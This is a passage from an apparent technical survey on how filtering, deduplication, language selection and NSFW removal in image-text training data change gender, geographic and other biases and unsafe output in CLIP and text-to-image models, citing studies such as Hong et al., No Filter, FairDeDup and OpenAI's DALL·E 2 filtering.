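Google researchers rewrote the alt-texts in Conceptual 12M (CC12M) much more lightly. To protect privacy, they replaced people's names with a marker for "person" and left most other words alone. They edited their earlier Conceptual Captions corpus more heavily and, as Udandarao and colleagues note, it contains no proper nouns. *Vision Language Transformers* (2023) reproduces an alt-text about a Pakistani worker clearing debris from a hotel in Balakot, which became "a worker helps to clear the debris" in that corpus.

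This may reduce bias because names often signal gender, ethnicity or religion, and a model trained without them can't learn to associate them with crime, as the advertisements in Latanya Sweeney's study did. Removing "Pakistani" also removes one association between a nationality and disasters.

Rewriting a caption does not remove the person's face from the picture. If the caption of a man's photograph says that he was arrested, replacing his name leaves the link between his appearance and the arrest intact. The replacement may even strengthen that link, because the caption no longer ties the arrest to one named individual. Heavier rewriting also removes a group's name, even from captions that portray the group well, so an auditor who searches the text for "Pakistani" will no longer find the pictures that had the word in their captions.

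No study seems to have isolated the effect of replacing names on a model's bias. Doing so would require training two models on the same pictures, one with the original names in the captions and one with the names replaced. Comparing models trained on Conceptual 12M and LAION-400M can't isolate the effect, because the two corpora also differ in size, sources and filtering. Replacing names also doesn't make a caption fit its picture. In the hand-checked samples, 14.5% of the captions in Conceptual 12M and 18% of those in Conceptual Captions were irrelevant, compared with 7% in LAION-400M.

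## Filtering for quality, language and duplicates

Rewriting captions is expensive, so most developers delete pairs with poor captions instead. Many also discard all text that isn't in English, and some delete near-duplicate images to save computing time. These deletions make models more accurate on standard tests or cheaper to train, but they also change who appears in the corpus, because the deleted pairs are not a random sample.

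### Who passes the CLIP filter

Hong and colleagues repeated DataComp's CLIP filtering on the small version of CommonPool, keeping the highest-scoring 30% of its 12.8 million pairs. They calculated each group's pass rate, the share of its pairs that the filter kept. If the filter removed pairs at random, every group would have a pass rate of about 30%.

Pass rates differed widely by language. A language detector labelled 35.5% of 100,000 random texts as English, and 48% of those passed. Since about 30% of all pairs pass, the rate for the other texts must have been about 20%. English therefore rises from 35.5% of the raw corpus to about 57% of the filtered one. Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the next highest pass rates. OpenAI trained its CLIP model on English text, so an accurate caption in another language can still score low.

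Websites with non-Western country domains or hosted in non-Western countries also had low pass rates. Hosting location is a rough guide to a site's origin, because its server may be in another country. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English texts, the gap between Western and non-Western sources shrank, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates. Language therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the geographic skew.

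For gender, the researchers used about 11,000 pictures in which Amazon Rekognition had found exactly one face. Pictures labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after it. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already smaller. The male pass rate was only 3.8 percentage points higher. If $M$ and $F$ are the numbers of pictures before filtering and $p_M$ and $p_F$ the pass rates, the ratio afterwards is

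$$\frac{M'}{F'}=\frac{M}{F}\cdot\frac{p_M}{p_F}$$

Filtering raised the ratio of pictures of men to pictures of women from 1.421 to 1.639, so the share of men's pictures it keeps, $p_M$, must be 1.153 times the share of women's, $p_F$. The two shares also differ by 3.8 percentage points, so $p_M$ is 28.6% and $p_F$ is 24.8%. For every 1,000 pictures of women and 1,421 of men in the raw corpus, the filter keeps about 248 of women and 406 of men.

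Women's share of these pictures fell only from 41.3% to 37.9%, a smaller change than the jump from 42.1% to 63.9% suggests. Chance is unlikely to explain the 3.8-point gap, because the sampling error is only about 1.7 points either way. When the researchers labelled gender with CLIP and the Chicago portraits instead, the filter kept 847 of 3,070 pictures of men (27.6%) and 608 of 2,444 pictures of women (24.9%). This 2.7-point gap is smaller and only just outside sampling error. Because it comes from the same set of pictures, it mainly shows that the result doesn't depend on Rekognition's labels.

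The direction of the gap depends on age. Below about 20, pictures of girls and young women are more common than pictures of boys and young men and pass the filter more often. Above 20, both patterns reverse, and pictures of older women pass much less often than pictures of older men. The filter therefore adds to a distortion that Guilbeault and colleagues found across the web, where women look younger than men.

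The results for race, however, show that exclusion amplification is not a general rule. The CLIP-based method labelled 66.8% of the faces White, yet White faces had the second-lowest pass rate. Asian faces had the lowest and Black faces the highest (35% for Black men and 29% for Black women), so the filter slightly raised the share of Black people in this sample.

If CLIP gives higher scores to stereotyped captions, the filter could keep many pictures of a group and still make its portrayal worse. Captions that mention Latino or Asian identity passed the filter more often when they also mentioned women than when they mentioned men. Hong and colleagues link this to the long history of sexualised portrayals of Latina and Asian women.

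### Identity words and caption quality

In Hong and colleagues' keyword search, captions with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed much less often than captions with other identity words, which passed at a high rate. For example, 61% of captions that mention women passed, twice the rate for the whole corpus, probably because a caption that mentions a person is usually in English and describes something visible. LGBTQ+ words may score lower partly because sexual orientation is rarely visible in a photograph, so CLIP has little in the picture to match them with. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered pairs is trained on fewer pictures whose captions name these groups.

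Captions with "technology", "career" or "person" were more likely to pass the filter if they also mentioned men, and captions with "queen", "girl" or "valentines" were more likely to pass if they also mentioned women. These examples are suggestive, but the researchers picked the 20 widest gaps in each direction from all words that appeared in at least 100 captions. With so few captions per word, some of those gaps are probably due to chance. Contrary to expectations, captions that named well-paid or prestigious jobs were slightly less likely to pass.

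Hong and colleagues warn that none of these differences proves that CLIP treats groups unequally, because the groups may differ in the quality of their captions. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category of website, 20 points above the next. If men appear more often than women on sites with careful captions, even a fair filter would keep more pictures of men. A better test would compare groups within one kind of website, or give CLIP captions that differ only in the identity word. The researchers left such tests to future work.

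The filtered corpus contains a smaller share of women whatever the cause, so for a developer who wants a representative corpus, the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If CLIP is biased, a different scoring model may help. If women's pictures have worse captions, rewriting those captions would keep more of the pictures.

### Do better filters make models more biased?

Hong and colleagues did not train any models, so their audit can't show whether a change in the corpus affects a model. Ghate and colleagues compared 131 CLIP models that developers had already trained on 26 datasets. The models covered 55 architectures and had between 102 million and 5 billion parameters.

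The researchers ran 26 association tests on each model. Each test measures whether the model associates one group's names or portraits with pleasant words or pictures more strongly than another group's. The effect size $d$ is again a standardised difference of cosine similarities. A positive $d$ means the model shows the bias that people usually show, for example by placing European American names closer to pleasant words than it places African American names.

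The 131 models and 26 tests gave 3,406 effect sizes, which the researchers analysed with a mixed-effects regression. For model $i$ and type of test $j$, leaving out some terms that let the effects of size vary between types of test, it is

$$d_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log(\text{parameters})+\beta_2\,\text{architecture}+\beta_3\,\text{dataset}+\beta_4\log(\text{pairs})+u_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

The term $u_j$ gives each type of test its own baseline, so tests with large effects in every model don't distort the comparison. The researchers grouped the datasets into families and used Conceptual 12M, in which Google had replaced people's names, as the reference. A coefficient of 0.4 for a family therefore means that models trained on it have effect sizes 0.4 higher, on average, than comparable models trained on Conceptual 12M.

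| Dataset family | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DFN (chosen by a filtering network) | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| Merged-2B | 0.396 | 0.145 to 0.646 |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| DataComp | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| WebImageText | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |
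| YFCC15M (Flickr photographs) | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 |

All of these except YFCC15M were significant at the researchers' threshold of 1%. No architecture was significant, nor was the number of parameters or training pairs. The number of training pairs had a p-value of 0.037, so it would have been significant at the more common 5% threshold.

DFN, which uses a neural network trained specifically to select good pairs from CommonPool, has the highest coefficient. A model trained on one of the DFN datasets reached 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet, higher than models trained on LAION-2B-en or DataComp-1B. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters of this kind improve accuracy but worsen societal bias.

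The evidence that stricter selection causes more bias is thin. If it did, models trained on DataComp, a more curated selection from CommonPool, should score higher than models trained on CommonPool itself, but they score slightly lower (0.360 against 0.399). Models trained on DFN score higher than both, but the three intervals overlap widely. This overlap doesn't prove that the families are equal, because every coefficient shares the uncertainty of the same reference. The comparison is also observational, because the models came from different laboratories with different training methods.

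It is also unclear how much of the coefficient is about social groups, because the regression gives each dataset a single coefficient for all 26 tests. Eight of the tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. Six compare women with men, and count a model as more biased if it places women closer to pleasant things. The other 12 are on race and age.

More accurate models tend to have learned every association more firmly, including that flowers are nicer than insects. Across the models, accuracy on 35 standard tasks correlated with the flower effect at 0.56 and with the instrument effect at 0.78. For race, the correlation was significant only when both the people and the pleasant things were pictures (0.35). DFN's high coefficient may therefore partly reflect how well its models learned. Separate coefficients for the race and age tests would show whether its models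 are also more prejudiced.

Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on filtering as part of their study of 100 billion pairs. They used OpenAI's CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs from their pool and drew another 5 billion English pairs at random for comparison. A classifier they had trained on raw web data selected a third set of the same size. They trained a model with the same architecture on each set.

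Models trained on the CLIP-filtered set gave the best results on standard tests such as ImageNet. But models trained on either filtered set did worse than those trained on the random set on tests with pictures from many countries. The random set matched the CLIP-filtered set in language and number of pairs, so neither can explain the CLIP filter's worse results on these tests. This is good evidence that quality filtering improves recognition of Western pictures but worsens recognition of pictures from elsewhere. It is little evidence about stereotypes, because most of the study's fairness measures are accuracy scores for different regions and incomes.

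### Training only on English text

An English-only corpus excludes all other languages, whereas a CLIP filter only favours English. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this exclusion at Google DeepMind by training the same CLIP-style model on three versions of WebLI: only pairs with English text, pairs in all languages, and the same worldwide pictures with all text machine-translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion examples, and trained three models per version to measure chance variation. The table gives the percentage correct.

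| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Finding the caption for a COCO picture | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

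The translated worldwide version did better than the English-only version on all four geographically diverse tests, but worse on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries. All these differences exceeded chance variation. Without translation, the gains on household objects and GeoDE were too small to distinguish from chance. The test labels are in English, which favors models trained only on English text.

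An English-only model mistook two landmarks for similar-looking buildings in Canada. It labelled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower, and the cathedral in São Paulo as a basilica in Montreal.

The English filter reduced object recognition most for poor households. On Dollar Street, which records the monthly income of the home in each photograph, the English-only model recognised 62.4% of objects in the richest homes and 29.9% in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. The gap was 27.4 points for the model trained on translated worldwide data.

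The researchers also tested how well they could predict the country where a photograph was taken from the models' image representations. For each model, they fitted a simple classifier using up to 25 example pictures per country. On GeoDE, the classifier identified the right country for 23.2% of pictures with the English-only model, 37.1% with the worldwide model and 36.5% with the translated one. Translation made little difference because the test doesn't use any text. A model needs information about location to recognise local objects, but it could also use it to attach stereotypes to a country. Pouget and colleagues did not measure social stereotypes, which they treat as a separate question.

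Developers can recover part of the loss without giving up accuracy on ImageNet. Pouget and colleagues trained one model on the translated worldwide data for about five-sixths of the run, then finished on English pairs. It scored 70.3% on ImageNet, about the same as the English-only model, and 45.9% on landmarks, recovering 2 of the 5.6 points lost to the English filter. A half-and-half mixture throughout training recovered 4.5 points on landmarks but lost 0.7 on ImageNet. Starting with English pairs and adding worldwide data at the end worked less well, because it raised the landmark score but lowered the ImageNet score by about two points.

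The developers of an English-only model could pass a multilingual test and still not notice that their model fails on everyday objects in poor homes. On Crossmodal-3600, a set of pictures with captions in 36 languages, the three versions did not differ significantly when the researchers used English captions or English translations. Most of the set's pictures from non-Western countries looked like tourist photographs, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars.

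### Collecting more data without a quality filter

A developer could collect so many pairs that rare subjects appear often enough for a model to learn them, instead of choosing pairs more carefully. Wang and colleagues' corpus of 100 billion pairs offers a test of this approach because they applied no quality or language filter to it. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on standard Western tests (p = 0.9), but it did on tests of cultural diversity (p = 0.002).

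It also helped with low-resource languages. For the largest model, the average error in matching pictures and captions fell from 73.7% to 70.9% for seven such languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, compared with a fall from 43.1% to 41.8% for the other languages. Māori makes up 0.001% of the corpus, which is only about a million pairs even at this scale, and the model still failed on about 99% of attempts.

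Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy gaps between regions and between income groups shrank. The regional gap did narrow for all three model sizes, but the income gap on Dollar Street went from 29.9 to 29.0 points in the small model, from 29.8 to 30.4 in the medium one and from 33.0 to 32.1 in the large one. These changes are too small and inconsistent to count as an improvement. Removing the English filter narrowed the same gap by 5 points in the experiment by Pouget and colleagues, so the choice of languages seems to matter more for poor households than adding another 90 billion pairs.

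More data did not reduce gender bias either. When the models had to label random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female", they labeled about 85% of them "male" at every corpus size.

Changing the mixture of languages is easier than collecting more pairs. Wang and colleagues raised each of seven low-resource languages to 1% of the training data. This improved results in those languages and slightly lowered them in others, while results on English tests stayed about the same. They note that this agrees with Meta CLIP 2, a 2025 method for training CLIP on worldwide data. Raising a language's share doesn't add variety, though. Bringing Māori from 0.001% to 1% means training on the same million Māori pairs about a thousand times as often.

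### Removing near-duplicates

Web corpora contain many copies of the same picture and many different pictures of nearly the same thing. Removing these duplicates halves the compute needed for training with little loss of accuracy. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether deduplication also changes how models treat social groups.

The researchers started with an existing method called SemDeDup. It uses CLIP to sort the pictures into 50,000 clusters of similar ones, because checking every pair in LAION-400M would take about $10^{17}$ comparisons. Within each cluster, it treats pictures whose similarity exceeds a threshold as duplicates and keeps only the one farthest from the cluster's centre. The researchers set the threshold to remove half of the corpus.

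Removing duplicates can change the balance of groups. In a small trial on labelled pictures, the share of people outside the largest gender category fell from 32.9% to 31.9%, with similar drops for skin tone and age. FairDeDup tries to prevent this by changing which duplicate is kept. The developer lists groups in plain words, and the researchers used 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. For each set of duplicates within a cluster of similar pictures, the program finds the group that the pictures kept so far from that cluster resemble least, then keeps the duplicate that resembles that group most. It handles each cluster separately so that extra pictures of female nurses can't make up for missing pictures of female doctors.

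The researchers trained one CLIP model on the full LAION-400M and one on each reduced version. All three were about equally accurate on ImageNet. The first six rows of the table show the gap between two groups, in percentage points, in how often the model recognised people's roles, such as their occupation. The last three rows measure skew in the search results for 240 queries such as "a photo of a smart person". They use the natural logarithm of the most overrepresented group's share of the first 1,000 results divided by its share of the collection. This formula differs from the one Al Sahili and colleagues used, but 0 again means no skew.

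| Measure | Full corpus | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average gap | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender, largest gap | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Skin tone, average gap | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin tone, largest gap | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average gap | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, average gap | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Gender, search skew | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
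| Race, search skew | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Age, search skew | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

In these results, SemDeDup and FairDeDup each reduced some measures of bias and increased others. Ordinary deduplication with SemDeDup made every gender measure worse. In search results, the favoured gender went from about 13% above its share of the collection to about 17% above it. Most age measures improved slightly, and the results for skin tone and race were mixed. FairDeDup did better than SemDeDup on gender, skin tone and race, but worse on two of the three age measures in the table. Compared with the full corpus, FairDeDup lowered the race skew but raised the age skew.

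Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, since the researchers trained only one model on each version. They also trained every model for 16 passes through its data, so the models with half the pictures saw half as many examples. Without a model trained on a random half of LAION-400M, it is impossible to tell whether the larger gender gaps come from removing duplicates or from shorter training on less data.

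FairDeDup also depends on CLIP to decide who belongs to which group. From several similar pictures, it keeps the one that CLIP matches best with a phrase such as "a photo of a Black woman", which may be the most stereotypical. It can't balance groups that the clustering has already separated. If male and female dancers end up in different clusters, it has no women to choose from in the men's cluster.

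## Removing explicit images before training

Filters for explicit images are meant to stop a model from generating such images, but they also delete many harmless pictures of people, and more of women than of men. They can change how often a model produces explicit images on request, how often it sexualises people when the prompt is neutral, and how often it depicts women at all. A filter can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another, but discussions of filtering often conflate them.

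### How OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2

In 2022, OpenAI described how it had tried to remove sexual content and graphic violence from the training data for DALL·E 2, a text-to-image model that learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. For each category, the developers wrote a specification, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier on them. They then improved the classifiers through active learning, in which people label more pictures, chosen because the classifier is likely to get them wrong.

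To reduce false alarms, the developers had people label the pictures that the classifier flagged at a threshold low enough to catch nearly all the explicit ones, along with many harmless ones. Most of the flagged pictures were harmless, so the labellers saw little disturbing material. This method can't find explicit pictures that the classifier misses, so the developers also trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which explicit pictures they tended to miss. They then searched the unlabelled data for similar pictures and had people label those too.

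For the final run over the whole dataset, OpenAI chose a filter threshold that favoured recall (catching every bad picture) over precision (flagging only bad ones). It reasoned that a developer can teach a model something new with further training, but can't easily remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those pictures did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

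### Fewer women in the filtered model's pictures

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content when asked for it, but its pictures of people also changed. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost exclusively men.

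OpenAI did not train a third model on a random 95% of the data, but losing 5% of such a large dataset is unlikely to have this effect by itself. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI did not publish how many pictures it generated or what share showed women.

It did measure how filtering changed the data. The filters looked only at images, so the captions could serve as a separate check on what they removed. Filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. Both figures are above the 5% of images removed overall, so the filters were more likely to remove pictures of people than other pictures.

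OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the classifiers may have wrongly flagged women more often, as Leu and colleagues later found with other NSFW classifiers. *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a 2025 benchmark of filters for text corpora, also found that every filter based on rules or classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

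The gender imbalance also depends on the type of content filtered. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) reports that a sexual-content filter blocked 4.8% of generated pictures showing feminine-presenting people and 3.1% of those showing masculine-presenting people. Among violent pictures, however, masculine-presenting people were overrepresented. OpenAI's figures combine a sexual filter with a violence filter, so the imbalance from its sexual filter alone may have been larger than 14% against 6%.

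The caption counts explain the direction of the change but not its size. Filtering lowered the ratio of "woman" to "man" in captions by about 9%, since $0.86/0.94\approx0.915$. If the unfiltered model had drawn 30% women for "a ceo", the same drop in the ratio would leave 28%. The filters may have removed women in business settings at a much higher rate than women in general, or the model may have amplified a small change in the data. OpenAI could also have been misled by a small sample of generated pictures. OpenAI did not publish counts for captions that mention both "ceo" and "woman", which would have helped settle this.

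### Weighting the pictures that remain

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight during training. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures then show cats, and a model trained on them will draw too many cats. Multiplying the training loss (the error that training reduces) by 2 for every dog picture restores the balance, as if each dog picture appeared twice.

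Real pictures belong to many overlapping categories, and nobody knows in advance which ones a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of picture $x$ is

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is $0.8/0.2=4$. In the example with cats and dogs, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data. A dog picture therefore has a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, which gives it a weight of 1.5. Cat pictures get a weight of 0.75, so each dog picture counts twice as much as each cat picture.

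The method works only if this classifier is fairly weak. Every picture left in the filtered dataset has passed the filter, so a classifier powerful enough to reproduce the filter exactly would give them all the same weight, and the weighting would have no effect. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model. It could detect that a broad category had become rarer, but not whether a particular picture would have passed the filter.

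OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights. On prompts where OpenAI had noticed a bias, the model's pictures became much more like the unfiltered model's. When OpenAI recounted the captions and multiplied each by its picture's weight, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" both shrank to about 1%. Most of the other keywords it checked also moved closer to their original frequencies. These counts describe the weighted data, and OpenAI again gave no figures for the model's output.

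The repair restores the original bias because it aims to match the unfiltered data, and the model trained on that data already drew mostly male CEOs. OpenAI said explicitly that it only wanted to stop the filters from making the bias worse. Later in 2022, it tried to make pictures of people more diverse without changing the training data. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique applied "at the system level" when a prompt such as "firefighter" doesn't specify race or gender.

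### Loosening the filter

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important types, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and, OpenAI says, reduced the model's bias against generating women.

OpenAI did not publish a comparison of models trained with the old and new filters, so we can't tell how much the change helped. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, which came after the change, the people pictured tended to be White, young and female, though this may partly reflect what the users asked for. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports more female images in 28 of 30 professions. The looser filter may have had little to do with that result, because by then OpenAI had also tuned ChatGPT,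 which rewrites users' prompts for DALL·E 3, to describe more diverse people.

Stability AI also loosened its filter within weeks of releasing Stable Diffusion 2.0. The company had used LAION's NSFW classifier to remove adult content from the training data. According to its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, the company trained the model further on data from a less aggressive filter, which still removed adult content but wrongly flagged fewer images. The company did not report how many of the people in the removed images were women.

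Later Stable Diffusion models give little reason to expect that loosening the filter alone will restore the share of women in generated pictures. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that Stability AI appears to have returned to training on NSFW content with SDXL, released in 2023. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) generated 8,000 pictures for 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, and 76.4% of them showed men. Yet it found a somewhat stronger gender skew in SDXL than in version 1.5 or version 3 Medium. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering.

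### Explicit images on request

The best evidence on whether filtering stops explicit output comes from *No Safe Dose*, in which Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter text-to-image model on corpora with different shares of unsafe pictures. The starting corpus had 7.94 million pictures, almost all generated by other AI models. LlavaGuard, the image checker that Kanjula and colleagues used on LLaVA's data, flagged 96,000 of these (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers deleted all the flagged pictures to make one corpus and added duplicates of them to make two others.

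They then gave each model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts meant to produce sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe pictures. The table shows the percentage of generated pictures that LlavaGuard flagged. Its last column gives the share of all 10,000 pictures flagged for nudity or sexual content.

| Unsafe training pictures | All prompts | Adversarial prompts | Safe prompts | Nudity or sexual content |
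|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| 1.2% | 20.6 | 22.8 | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| 5% | 25.5 | 28.2 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| 9.6% | 26.4 | 29.2 | 0.5 | 9.0 |

Removing the original 1.2% therefore cut nudity and sexual content by about a third and all unsafe output by about a fifth, while standard measures of picture quality barely changed. The reduction is unlikely to be chance. The researchers trained five models on each of the first two corpora, and averaged over repeated rounds of generation, the five trained on filtered data produced 14.5% to 19.3% unsafe output, while the other five produced 21.6% to 22.0%.

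The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a corpus of 1 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A random sample of 1 million with the original unsafe share of 1.2% gave 21.5%, not significantly different from the full corpus. A larger corpus with the same share of explicit material therefore probably doesn't lead to more unsafe output, even though it contains more explicit pictures.

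But the model trained on filtered data still produced many unsafe pictures. To test whether this was because LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe training pictures, Friedrich and colleagues kept only pictures that four different classifiers all called safe, which removed another 14.7% of the data. The unsafe share of the output fell only to 13.6%. They conclude that the model can combine things it has learned from harmless pictures into an unsafe one. The measured share also depends on the classifier, since the four classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of the pictures from the model trained on LlavaGuard's filtered data.

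The unsafe share was higher, at 23.1%, for the model trained on 1.5 million filtered web images. The researchers did not train a matching model on unfiltered web images, so how much the filter helps on ordinary web data is still unknown.

Later training can undo much of the benefit. The researchers fine-tuned their models on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all rated safe by the four classifiers. Unsafe output rose to 25.3% for the filtered model and 26.6% for the one trained on the original corpus, narrowing the gap between them from 4 points to 1.3. Changing the text encoder, which processes prompts, reduced unsafe output more than filtering did. The filtered model's unsafe output rate was 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to disregard unsafe concepts, compared with 14.7% with ordinary CLIP.

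An earlier paper, *ToViLaG* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023), tested the effect of adding toxic data by fine-tuning existing models on sets in which 1% to 10% of the pairs were toxic. Its score, WInToRe, is the share of toxic prompts minus the share of toxic outputs, averaged over many thresholds for what counts as toxic. A lower score means a more toxic model. With 5% of pairs toxic in both picture and caption, Stable Diffusion's score fell from 80.1 to 77.9. Since the prompts stayed the same, the toxic share of its output rose by about two percentage points.

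Pairs with two toxic parts did more damage than pairs with only one, probably because they teach a model to connect offensive words with offensive pictures. The experiment is weaker evidence about filtering, because Stable Diffusion had already learned from LAION's unfiltered data. The 80.1 is also Stable Diffusion's score before any fine-tuning, and Friedrich and colleagues found that even safe fine-tuning data raised unsafe output, so the toxic pairs may not account for the whole drop.

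Kanjula and colleagues trained no model on their cleaned LLaVA data, so their work doesn't show how filtering affects a model's output. Stable Diffusion 2.0 allows a comparison, though only between released models. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) collected 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion and that were likely to produce inappropriate pictures. They generated ten pictures per prompt and checked them with two classifiers. For prompts in the sexual category, the flagged share fell from 35% with version 1.4 to 29% with the filtered version 2.0. It rose from 40% to 44% for hate and from 34% to 40% for harassment, so the overall share hardly changed (39% and 40%). Stability AI had filtered out only adult content, so one would expect little change in other categories. The small increases may come from the new text encoder or the different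 training data.

Filtering may also affect which models people choose to misuse. *Video Deepfake Abuse* found that Stable Diffusion versions trained on filtered data were used less for NSFW content, but notes that changes in architecture and users' preferences may have contributed.

Some developers could go further and remove a whole subject from the training data. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested removing pictures of children. They concluded that current filters of this kind give limited protection when a company keeps the model's weights private and none when it publishes them. The filtered models also became worse at depicting harmless subjects related to children, or depicted them differently.

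### Sexualised pictures from neutral prompts

A user who never asks for explicit pictures may still get sexualised ones. In the experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, filtering made no visible difference to the pictures from safe prompts, about 1% of which were unsafe with every corpus. The test is too limited to support their description of the effect of unsafe training data as invisible to ordinary users. Only 9 to 12 of the 1,000 pictures were unsafe for the first two corpora, so a change of half a percentage point could easily go unnoticed. The test could also miss sexualised pictures, because LlavaGuard looks for unsafe content and a model could give every woman a low neckline and a suggestive pose without triggering it.

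Schramowski and colleagues used prompts such as "japanese body" and "nigerian body" to generate 100 pictures for each of 50 countries with Stable Diffusion 1.4, then counted those with exposed genitals. The average was 35%, but for Japan it was over 75%. They found the same association in the training data. Of the 100 pictures in LAION-2B-en that CLIP placed closest to "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

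Schramowski and colleagues measured an average rate of 12% for these prompts with the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0, a third of the earlier rate. This is the best sign that filtering can reduce unrequested nudity, although the two versions differ in more than the filter. The researchers say the biased portrayals became less common but did not disappear. They published only the average for version 2.0, so it is unclear whether the gap between Japan and other countries narrowed as much as the average fell.

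Milder sexualisation seems to persist despite filtering. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), 60 social media users rated 1,200 generated pictures of people, and 22% contained sexualised content even though the models' training data was supposed to be "safe for work". Prompts with negative descriptions of appearance consistently produced pictures with higher NSFW ratings. The study had no matching models trained on unfiltered data, so the rate might have been higher without the filter.

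OpenAI ran into the same problem with DALL·E 3 after loosening its filters. An early version occasionally produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, such as one about a person enjoying a picnic. This happened with all genders but was most noticeable with women. OpenAI added a classifier that checks each finished picture. If the classifier flags a picture as suggestive, the model generates a new one while being steered away from such content. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7%.

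The looser filter let more pictures of women through, which may have made both ordinary and sexualised women more common in DALL·E 3's output. If so, it reduced some of the bias in how often women appear but added bias in how they are portrayed. Testing this would require giving the same neutral prompts to two models that differ only in the filter, then counting the women and the sexualised women in their output. Friedrich and colleagues did not record gender, but they have released their trained models to researchers, so someone could do this count for their filter without training new models.

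## Balancing groups by resampling or by adding synthetic images

A developer can balance groups in the training data by dropping some pairs that show an overrepresented group or by adding generated pictures of an underrepresented one. The developer chooses the share each group should have. Filtering out explicit pictures also changes the share of women, but by accident, and OpenAI's reweighting for DALL·E 2 only restored the shares from before filtering. Balancing works best for gender in CLIP models, but even there most of the measured association between gender and occupation remains.

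### Measuring both biases in a corpus and in a model

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, give definitions of representation bias and association bias that apply to a corpus and to a model trained on it. Let $s_k$ be 1 if a pair shows group $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\pi_k$ be the group's target share. The representation bias of the data is the largest gap between a group's share and its target:

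$$\mathrm{RB}_{\text{data}}=\max_k\,\bigl|\pi_k-\mathbb{E}[s_k]\bigr|$$

Let $y_r$ be 1 if the pair has label $r$, such as an occupation. The association bias of the data is the largest difference in how often a label appears with and without a group:

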